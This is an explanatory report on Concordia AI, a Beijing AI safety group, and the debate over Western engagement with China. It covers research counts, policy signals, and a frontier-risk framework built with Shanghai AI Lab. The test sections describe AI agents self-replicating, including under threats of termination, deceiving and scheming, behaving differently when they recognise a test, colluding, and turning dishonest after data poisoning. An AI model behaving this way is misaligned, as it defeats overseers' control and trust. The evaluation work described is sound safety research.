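# Concordia AI's case for Western engagement with China on AI safety, and its critics

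## What Concordia AI is and what the dispute is about

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. It advises Chinese companies and government bodies, tests models, and reports on Chinese research and policy to readers abroad. Its staff argue that Chinese experts, and increasingly the Chinese state, take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over AI systems. They conclude that China and the West can cooperate. Critics answer that "safety" in China primarily means political control, and that an organisation that brings the two sides together lends credibility to a government that censors and surveils.

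In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. Ng was speaking of American researchers in general, so these questions may not have come up at OpenAI. OpenAI was open to the subject, though. In September, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously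 optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) had reported that one of its executives saw communication between the two countries as a "starting place".

By then, people were already discussing a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had published an essay in September arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and Stan (2026) reported its reply under the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

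On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, takes the remark from the South China Morning Post. Yet in late 2023, in two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Communist Party's publicity department, Gao had noted the risk that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, the second of Concordia's surveys of the field, cite those articles as a sign that warnings had begun to reach party elites. The two views are compatible, but it is hard for an American researcher to know which is the better guide to what China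 will do.

### Brian Tse and his organisation

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, has worked in many of the places the organization now tries to connect. He graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast episode with Tse and Ng. *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), also lists a job as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety.

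Tse gave a fuller account in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He got into AI about ten years earlier, through Tsinghua University in Beijing and work in deep-learning hardware. The success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, got him interested in how societies should govern such systems. That interest took him to Britain, where he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford. He later advised the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. Around 2019 he also consulted for OpenAI on the social implications and release of early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, draw up one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

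He said he founded Concordia "around that time" but gave no year. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, its first survey of Chinese AI safety, about 160 pages, came out in October 2023 under the name Concordia Consulting. The May 2024 edition uses the current name, Concordia AI (安远AI in Chinese).

In that edition Concordia calls itself the only social enterprise in China with a focus on AI safety and governance, and it divides its work into three areas:

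- **Advising on Chinese AI governance.** Concordia served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, a body that four central government departments oversee. It also co-wrote a report on how to release foundation models openly and responsibly.
- **Building up technical safety research in China.** It organised what it describes as the country's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). In June 2023 it co-hosted a day-long forum on the subject at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference.
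- **Promoting international cooperation.** It attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and started an English-language newsletter, which by May 2024 had over 700 subscribers in AI labs, governments, think tanks and the media.

By 2025 Tse described the technical work more as direct collaboration with AI companies and laboratories. Concordia helps them write safety frameworks, and it co-wrote one with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that builds and tests large models. In July 2026 it expanded its own testing by launching the second version of a platform that monitors risks from frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

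Tse's interviewer suggested FAR.AI, an American research group that also supports international meetings, as Concordia's closest Western counterpart. Tse said the two had much in common but pointed out that Concordia is heavily involved in national policy and standard-setting. His own positions support this. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a staff profile, lists him as an adviser to the World AI Conference, an annual Shanghai event backed by the central government. He is also an expert member of the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee and an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology.

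### Money and independence

The 2024 survey ends with a conflict-of-interest statement in which Concordia calls itself independent and says that it has no ties to governments or political groups and takes no money from them. Concordia also discloses that it has received "consulting fees from various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore". It says that this consulting was unrelated to the survey and that the survey's findings rest on objective analysis.

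That is more than many think tanks disclose, but the statement gives no company names or amounts, so it is unclear whether the fees were a sideline or most of the budget, or whether the clients include developers whose safety practices Concordia assesses. The statement also rules out funding only from governments and political groups, not from private foundations, and the public record does not settle whether Western or Chinese donors have made grants to Concordia. Western philanthropists do fund related work. Founders Pledge, a charity that pools and directs entrepreneurs' donations, coordinated a $300,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, partly for unofficial dialogues on extreme risks from AI. That grant is not evidence of how Concordia is funded.

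Whatever its sources of funding, Concordia also depends on the goodwill of officials, companies and state-backed laboratories because it works inside China. Its staff reasonably present this closeness as the source of their knowledge, since an outsider would struggle to get the same access. A sceptic can fairly reply that it also gives them reasons to be tactful about the people and institutions they rely on.

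### What 人工智能安全 means

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of a Chinese term, 人工智能安全. The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, 安全, can mean "safety", "security" or both.

Zhou, Ng and Tse define AI safety as protection against broad harm from AI systems, whether by accident or misuse, and AI security as protection of the AI systems themselves against attack. It is a failure of safety if a model helps a terrorist design a pathogen, and a failure of security if a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that training has produced and that make the model work. Where a Chinese text could mean either, they write "AI safety/security". The double term also appears outside Concordia, in Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, which uses it for a 2025 report by a Chinese government think tank.

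In official use the term can also mean "content security", a sense that neither English word suggests. This is control of what a model may say, including political speech that the Chinese state bans. The clearest example is the standard for generative AI that TC260, the committee responsible for national cybersecurity standards, issued in February 2024. Most of it concerns the origin and content of training data and the text that models produce. For instance, a developer must check at least 4,000 samples from the training corpus, and 96% of them must comply. The standard also mentions "long-term" risks, including deception, self-replication and the use of AI in cyberattacks or in biological or chemical weapons. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that it contains no concrete measures for these risks.

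A count of Chinese policy documents on 人工智能安全 would include this standard without showing that most of its text is about content. Translation adds to the difficulty. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets domestic goals roughly every five years, called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China observed in its review of the year that the official English version uses "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security". The choice may signal a change of emphasis, but it may also mean very little, because the Chinese word is 安全 either way.

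### Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues

In diplomacy, Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and again in September 2026 around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the later talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, which overlooks the Geneva meeting. Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stall, and participants can try out ideas that no government has yet approved.

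Such talks on AI were still scarce in 2024, when Concordia counted eight between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and narrow models with dangerous uses, such as biological design. The United States and China alone had at least 40 dialogues on all subjects. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with few scientists or people from industry.

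The International Dialogues on AI Safety show what Track 2 talks can produce. Leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, convened the first two meetings in October 2023 and March 2024. At the second, in Beijing, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; and ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity. Such an agreement is evidence of what influential individuals will endorse, but it doesn't commit their employers or governments.

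An intermediary makes these exchanges possible. It works out whom to invite and persuades them to come, explains each side's vocabulary and institutions to the other, often chairs the discussion, and keeps up the contacts afterwards. Concordia does much of this. It translates Chinese experts' writings, and it briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, on its 2023 survey. Concordia AI reported at the time that it chaired a session on frontier AI in December 2023, at a governance forum organised by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Ng's duties have included Track 2 dialogues and relations with the United Nations, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

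Acting as an intermediary brings influence. A Western participant who reads no Chinese learns about Chinese opinion largely through the experts the intermediary invites and the documents it chooses to translate. If the selection leans towards people who worry about catastrophe, the participant will think the worry is more widespread than it is.

### The two positions

Concordia AI disputes the belief that "China will never slow down their AI development" or does not care about safety at all. Nathan, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, had recently heard people discussing AI policy at a conference in Berkeley, including technical staff of leading developers, take this for granted. In a piece for Time, excerpted in Concordia AI's *Op-Ed*, Tse calls this reasoning flawed and says it gives cover to "a reckless race to the bottom". Concordia argues that Chinese scientists and a growing number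 of officials recognise the same catastrophic risks as their Western colleagues, so the two sides can agree on practical measures, and Western governments and companies cannot use China as an excuse for their own inaction.

The Chinese state polices what AI models say, and critics think this is mainly what its officials mean by 安全 ("safety"), whatever scientists say at international meetings. They doubt that expert warnings can restrain a leadership that wants growth and power from AI. They also think Western laboratories and institutes help legitimize censorship and surveillance carried out in the name of "safety" when they treat state-backed Chinese bodies as respectable safety partners.

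The two camps disagree first about whether Chinese experts who warn of catastrophe are sincere or are telling foreign colleagues what they want to hear.

They also disagree about whether the concern affects policy and practice, which it may not do even if the experts are sincere. Concordia's own newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considers it unlikely in the near term. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the voluntary safety commitments it signed at the Seoul AI summit, though the article called compliance patchy worldwide.

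The remaining disagreement is over whether engagement legitimizes censorship and surveillance. Critics are concerned about the credit the Chinese government gains from meetings such as the Bletchley summit, but foreign recognition can also strengthen the people inside China who want more attention to AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that including prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley, and in a global statement on extinction risk, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranks below economic growth.

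## Concordia's argument and the evidence in its reports

In his 2025 op-ed for Time, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.," Brian Tse argues that China cares about AI safety, citing work by both its researchers and its government. He is responding to people who say that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, and that racing ahead is safer in the long run because China does not care about safety anyway. If Tse is right about China, Americans can no longer use that reason to avoid regulation, and the two countries have something to agree on.

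Concordia AI reprinted the op-ed's opening, most of which concerns the Chinese state. Tse cites Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. "For Chinese leaders, safety isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite", Tse writes. He adds that Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session that April, and that the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before generative AI is released to the public, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.

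Tse rejects the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety and concludes that cooperation is feasible, but the second conclusion needs more evidence. To refute the claim, he only has to show that serious people in China do care and that the government has put some effort into the problem. Cooperation is feasible only if that concern still influences decisions when it conflicts with growth or with the rivalry with the United States. Concordia has collected much more evidence that the concern exists than that it influences decisions in such conflicts.

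In their October 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Tse and his host Nathan discussed what the countries could do together: agree on red lines, share risk management frameworks, and prepare emergency protocols. Tse also described Chinese developers as less preoccupied than Americans with when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and more interested in practical applications. A company that isn't racing towards AGI is less likely to cut corners to get there, but it also has less reason to prepare for the dangers.

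Nathan added his own argument that China is not racing at any cost, since it refused the Nvidia H20 chips that Washington had made available. But China also wants to be self-sufficient in AI, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and that explains the refusal at least as well, because buying American chips would work against that goal.

### Four editions of the survey

Concordia has published *State of AI Safety in China* four times since 2023. The first edition, in October 2023, identified at least 13 notable laboratories doing technical safety research. It also found that talk of extreme risks, once confined to a few experts, had become common at major AI conferences within a year. But the report found that China was not using its algorithm registry, or its security reviews for some AI services, to address frontier risks, and that companies were largely passive. They had published general ethics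 principles, and the tests they reported covered false or toxic answers but not dangerous capabilities.

For the May 2024 edition, Concordia built databases of research papers, policy documents and unofficial dialogues. It counted 11 key research groups and nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety, up from 6 previously. *The State of AI Safety in China* again acknowledges limits. National leaders were promoting faster development and stronger safety together, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and the government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. Public opinion was hard to gauge. In a poll by a state-backed news outlet, 63% of respondents agreed that AI might lead to a loss of control, but over two-thirds of them were under 35, and it was unclear what "loss of control" meant in the question.

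By the 2025 edition Concordia had documented about 31 groups, Tse told The Cognitive Revolution, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

Concordia AI's latest edition, released on 14 July 2026, covers the year to June. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the edition identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and that Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten. A column in Jewish World Review highlights another finding, that official concern has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies deploy agents that act on a user's behalf. If the rules show this shift, it answers part of the critics' complaint about what 安全 means.

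### Experts who warn of catastrophe

The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the five red lines. Besides Fu Ying and the two company figures already mentioned, the signatories included Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, and leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI. The group also wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level. In its declarations, it said that loss of control could lead to human extinction. At another meeting in Venice that September, participants called for frontier safety frameworks and global funding for safety research, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024.

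Some Chinese scientists have warned about the dangers of AI to audiences at home, which is the best answer to sceptics who may suspect that they sign such statements to please foreign colleagues. Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi and other top leaders on AI in 2018, wrote of the "extinction of humanity" in articles for two party newspapers and called for AI to be controllable and aligned. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

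Other domestic warnings are harder to interpret. An engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission wrote that loss of control could be an existential risk, but most of the article was about generative AI's threat to political, military and economic security.

The IDAIS participants asked governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance, and some of the same scientists made this request in a joint paper. Kai-Fu Lee (founder of the AI company 01.AI), Zhang Ya-Qin (a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu) and Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI) proposed minimums of between 10% and 20% of funding or staff. Concordia noted that the idea had been essentially absent from Chinese discussion before. Actual public funding was far smaller. The National Natural Science Foundation's first call for projects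 on value alignment offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only two of its six research directions concerned safety.

The number of experts who think this way may be small. In its 2024 edition, Concordia describes those who agreed on the red lines as a "small but influential group", and says support for minimum spending came particularly from the same people. The Carnegie Endowment likewise traces the concern to a small group of scientists, with Fu Ying, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao promoting it among policymakers. Yao and Xue are also on the steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), whose other members include Zhang Ya-Qin, Tse himself and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab.

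In its review of 2024, Concordia also selects experts who expressed worries about frontier risks. It cites data and space as the reasons, and acknowledges that others see things differently. This is a reasonable way to map a movement, but it doesn't show how large the movement is. Researchers who work on safety also don't necessarily believe a catastrophe is coming. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), Nathan recalls asking a professor with many safety papers whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of an AI disaster. The professor said they did not and wondered whether Americans really did.

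### What the paper count measures

The growth in research is Concordia's most quoted finding. The figures come from different editions and updates of its reports and are not all of the same kind.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| Following six months | nearly 15 on average | 11 (May 2024) |
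| 2024, to mid-December | 18 on average | 24 (December 2024) |
| June 2025 | about 36 in the month | about 31 (2025 edition) |
| April 2026 | 57 in the month | 28 (July 2026) |

Nathan found 50 to 60 papers a month in Concordia's database by mid-2026, so April 2026 was not an outlier. He says the monthly number has risen more than tenfold since 2023, from "a couple" of papers. Concordia's own average for 2023 was about seven a month, which makes the rise seven- to ninefold. The rise was also uneven. At the end of 2024 Concordia thought interest might have levelled off, but output roughly doubled by the following June.

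Under its 2024 rules, Concordia counted a paper or preprint if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it studied frontier models, mostly large models or models for scientific research. Concordia left out safety work on smaller models to keep the dataset clear-cut. It counted a group as "key" if at least one of the group's researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three such papers.

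Much of the work counted under these rules has little to do with catastrophe. Alignment was the largest category, and many papers covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), watermarks and deepfake detection. Shanghai AI Lab contributed one benchmark with questions on biological, chemical and cyber harms, and another that tests, among other things, for Chinese values such as harmony. Some of the later work is directly about loss of control, including papers Nathan lists on models that copy themselves and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The label "Chinese" is also applied loosely. The groups in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, and staff in the United States did the relevant work at ByteDance Research.

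It is unclear whether Concordia has applied the same rule throughout. It openly tightened its criteria for key groups in 2024, which is why their number fell from 13 to 11 while output grew. The rise to 24 by December is harder to assess. The May list required three papers within the past year, but by December the database covered about 20 months. If Concordia counted papers over the whole period, some groups qualified only because they had more time to publish. The paper count has a similar weakness even if the rule never changed, because as researchers of all kinds move from small models to large ones, work that would once have fallen outside the definition now falls inside it.

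The totals also don't show what share of Chinese AI research goes to safety, because they come without a figure for the whole field. Conference programmes give a rough idea of how much attention safety gets, though not how much research. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 15 of 107 forums in 2024 dealt with safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before. At the Zhongguancun Forum, another large state-backed event, none of the seven AI forums did. A comparison with the West is even less reliable, because Nathan's estimate for the United States and other English-speaking countries, between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, came from asking AI models.

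Even an accurate count of papers would reveal little about companies, since most of the groups are at universities. Concordia had found safety groups at only two private companies by May 2024 and at five by the end of that year. In the 2024 edition it calls internal ethics and governance at companies "largely a black box". Ant Group said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, a figure outsiders could not verify. Zhipu and DeepSeek had described efforts to make their models follow human intentions and avoid harmful content, but no tests for frontier risks. Disclosure has remained rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests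 without publishing the results.

### The 3,500 products and other signs of state action

Most of the 3,500 removed products that the op-ed cites must have been small apps and services, not frontier models. Only 302 generative AI services had registered with the government by the end of 2024, and the nine developers that SemiAnalysis studied released 857 models in nearly six years. The removals sound more like enforcement against dangerous AI than the op-ed's other examples do, but Tse gives no reason for them.

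China also had few, if any, binding rules on frontier risks at the time, so a product could hardly be non-compliant on those grounds. By Concordia's own account, the registration process tests mainly for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. In the autumn of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, was still in no hurry to add binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. So the regulators probably removed the products for things like banned content, fraud or missing registration, though a reader of Time would not guess this from a sentence in an article about AI safety.

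The same problem affects the mandatory assessments. They are real and demanding, since the regulator gets access to a model before release and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. But the assessor's question bank concentrates on matters such as "core socialist values". The op-ed's claim that China issued more standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined refers to national AI standards of every kind, not only those on safety.

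Still, these examples are evidence that the Chinese state is able and willing to restrict its AI industry. Nathan emphasizes the roughly six months in 2023 when companies with finished chatbots could not launch them because officials were still writing the rules. Concordia has argued since the first edition of its report that the government could use the same regulatory powers to address frontier risks. But it also reports that in 2023 regulators relaxed their strict first draft of the generative AI rules after industry complained. If they gave way on content, which they care about a great deal, they might give way even more readily on a burdensome rule against more speculative dangers.

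The official statements are better evidence of concern about frontier risks. They have become more specific since the op-ed, for instance on loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) shows this in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body. It is less certain that the experts are driving policy. Geopolitechs describes a lively academic debate on AI governance, much of which seems to have "limited influence on actual policymaking".

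### Whether the two governments can cooperate

When Tse wrote, official talks on AI had been stalled since May 2024, which he called a missed opportunity. He could already point to one result, the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China and the United States had also co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI that year. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar case in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, and observed that experts from the two countries were still talking seriously about AI risks.

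Events have since borne out part of the argument. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. The channel is close to the emergency protocols that Tse had discussed a year earlier. This cooperation is modest, because neither country has to give anything up.

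The United States and China did not agree to slow down. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", which supports the American belief that Beijing would refuse one. But Donald Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Washington did not ask for a slowdown, which weakens the case for blaming China for the absence of one.

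## Work with Shanghai AI Lab, and how far expert concern reaches policy

Experts who worry about catastrophe can affect what China does only if they have access to the institutions that build, regulate and negotiate over AI. Concordia's most important partner among these institutions is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab). The two organisations together wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks, and the lab's director has a role in drafting national standards.

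Shanghai AI Lab is one of China's "New R&D Institutes", which are state-backed research centres. MERICS's *Profile*, a note on the lab from the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, gives no budget but says such centres have excellent resources and attract world-leading researchers. The lab develops large models, including the InternLM series, and leads Chinese work on standards for such models.

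Zhou Bowen became director of Shanghai AI Lab in July 2024. He had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and later ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. He favours building AGI and wants strong safeguards around it. In his first major speech as director, he called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety and compared AGI to nuclear fusion.

MERICS recommends that Europeans work with Shanghai AI Lab. Its source for the claim that the lab leads technical safety research in China is Concordia, which later co-authored work with the lab, so a European official who follows this advice is partly relying on Concordia's opinion of its own partner.

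### How the risk framework works

The lab and Concordia published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from the model's tendency to undermine human control, although the domain also includes a gradual decline in human oversight. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions.

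The framework then analyses each risk by deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). It sets two kinds of threshold: red lines, which are outcomes it defines as intolerable, and yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and serve as early warnings.

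One example is the risk of self-replication, in which an AI agent installs working copies of itself on other machines without human supervision. The threat source is the model, not a criminal or a terrorist. The environment matters because a chatbot that can only answer questions has no way to copy itself, while an agent with access to a cluster of servers might. The agent also needs the capability to move its weights and application code to another machine and set up the software required to run them.

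Testers put an agent in such an environment and see what it does. If the model stays in the green zone, below the yellow line, its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, for example by limiting which machines the agent can reach. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough. In the lab's first tests, most models were in the green zone for self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were in the yellow zone.

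### What the lab's tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported the first round of tests in July 2025, in which none of the 18 models crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026? |
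|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | no model over the yellow line | yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | yellow zone possible for most models | no |
| Persuasion and manipulation | most models in the yellow zone | yes |
| Deception and scheming | most green, some reasoning models yellow | yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | no model over the yellow line | yes |
| Self-replication | most green, some reasoning models yellow | yes |
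| Collusion between AI agents | no zone given | no |

The lab also noticed that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the report, under the same title, in February. They tested 13 models, eight from six Chinese developers. They expanded one cyberattack benchmark to 32 environments. In a separate set of hacking challenges, models solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. This finding applies to models available by the end of January 2026, and such results go out of date quickly.

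Some of the other findings may last longer. Flaws in only 1–5% of a model's training data were enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A new training method cut models' susceptibility to manipulation by up to 62% without making them less capable, but safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection for agents that expand their own memory and tools. The self-replication tests gained a harder scenario in which the agent faces persistent threats of termination.

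Biological and chemical risks were not among the updated areas, a significant gap because the 2025 report's conclusions about them were its least certain and it called for detailed threat modelling and closer assessment.

No Chinese developer appears to have agreed to be bound by the results. Under the framework, a red result means suspension, but neither the lab nor Concordia has the power to suspend another organisation's model. Both rounds tested competitors' models but left out the lab's own InternLM models, and the lab has not published comparable results for them. The tests are still useful to a regulator deciding what to measure. They would have much more force if TC260, the national standards committee, wrote the thresholds into a standard.

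### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia also tests models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform started with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and follows models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The launch announcement, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia built it because developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and aren't independently verified, and occasional tests by outsiders don't track changes over time.

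In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Safeguards against misuse include refusing to help with a cyberattack. Safety against loss of control depends more on what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives its user. Developers probably have stronger commercial and legal reasons to work on refusals, since journalists and regulators can easily reproduce a dangerous answer. The platform follows developers in several countries, though, so the finding is not evidence that Chinese companies in particular neglect loss of control.

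In August, after launching the platform's second version, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may explain some of the increase, but the first report had also recorded rises, so the direction is consistent.

### The safety forums in Shanghai

Concordia launched the new version at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where it has hosted a safety forum in each of the past three years.

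The forum on 5 July 2024 covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. According to Concordia AI, the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Gao Wen, Zhang Ya-Qin and members of the UN's advisory body on AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference. Concordia held its own forum there again.

In 2026 Bengio and Zhou returned, and Xue Lan, Alondra Nelson (a former White House science adviser) and Amandeep Singh Gill (the UN's envoy for digital technologies) also spoke. They discussed models with downloadable weights, AI that improves itself, and global governance. Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, especially about the risks from frontier models.

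The forums have given Concordia a place to present its work and kept the same senior people in contact from year to year. They are not known to have produced binding commitments from companies or governments. That is normal for a conference, but it means a list of eminent speakers is weak evidence of influence.

Xi Jinping's keynote speech at WAIC in 2026 is stronger evidence. It was his first time attending in person (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from a Stanford project, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that Xi explicitly mentioned "loss of control" (失控). He had used the term in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known mention of it as a risk of AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that he also called for new AI laws, systems to monitor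 risks, and emergency responses. She expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release.

Arcesati is more doubtful about what the policy language means. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she finds it unclear whether the leadership worries about alignment in the sense that international safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation for the change in tone. Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while their models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to take up concerns that other countries share if it wants to be seen as a leader. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and adds that China still imposes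 only modest requirements on the underlying models.

For Concordia's case, it is enough if officials can now work on loss of control without having to explain why the subject matters. A public speech by Xi probably helps with that, even if he hasn't fully absorbed the scientists' arguments.

### Standards and a Chinese safety institute

Zhou Bowen also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. This is the most direct known route from Concordia's circle into regulation, because it gives the director of the lab that co-wrote the framework a formal role in drafting national standards. By late September 2026 TC260 had released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says the latest governance framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises TC260's work, recognises loss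 of control and AI-related biological risks.

Zhou and his colleagues plausibly helped put those risks there, but the public record does not show who proposed which passage. Other people could have done it, since Chinese officials also read foreign research. Recognising a risk is also a much smaller step than requiring a developer to test for it and stop if the result is bad.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is another sign that the experts have gained some standing. China was absent in November 2024 when safety institutes from nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of their network, and MERICS reported speculation about whether China would create an institute or a looser group of them. CnAISDA followed in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it grew out of the same small circle of scientists and policy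 advisers who had promoted concern about extreme risks, and its early role was mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. This makes it useful to foreign governments looking for someone to talk to, but it has much less bearing on what Chinese developers do.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

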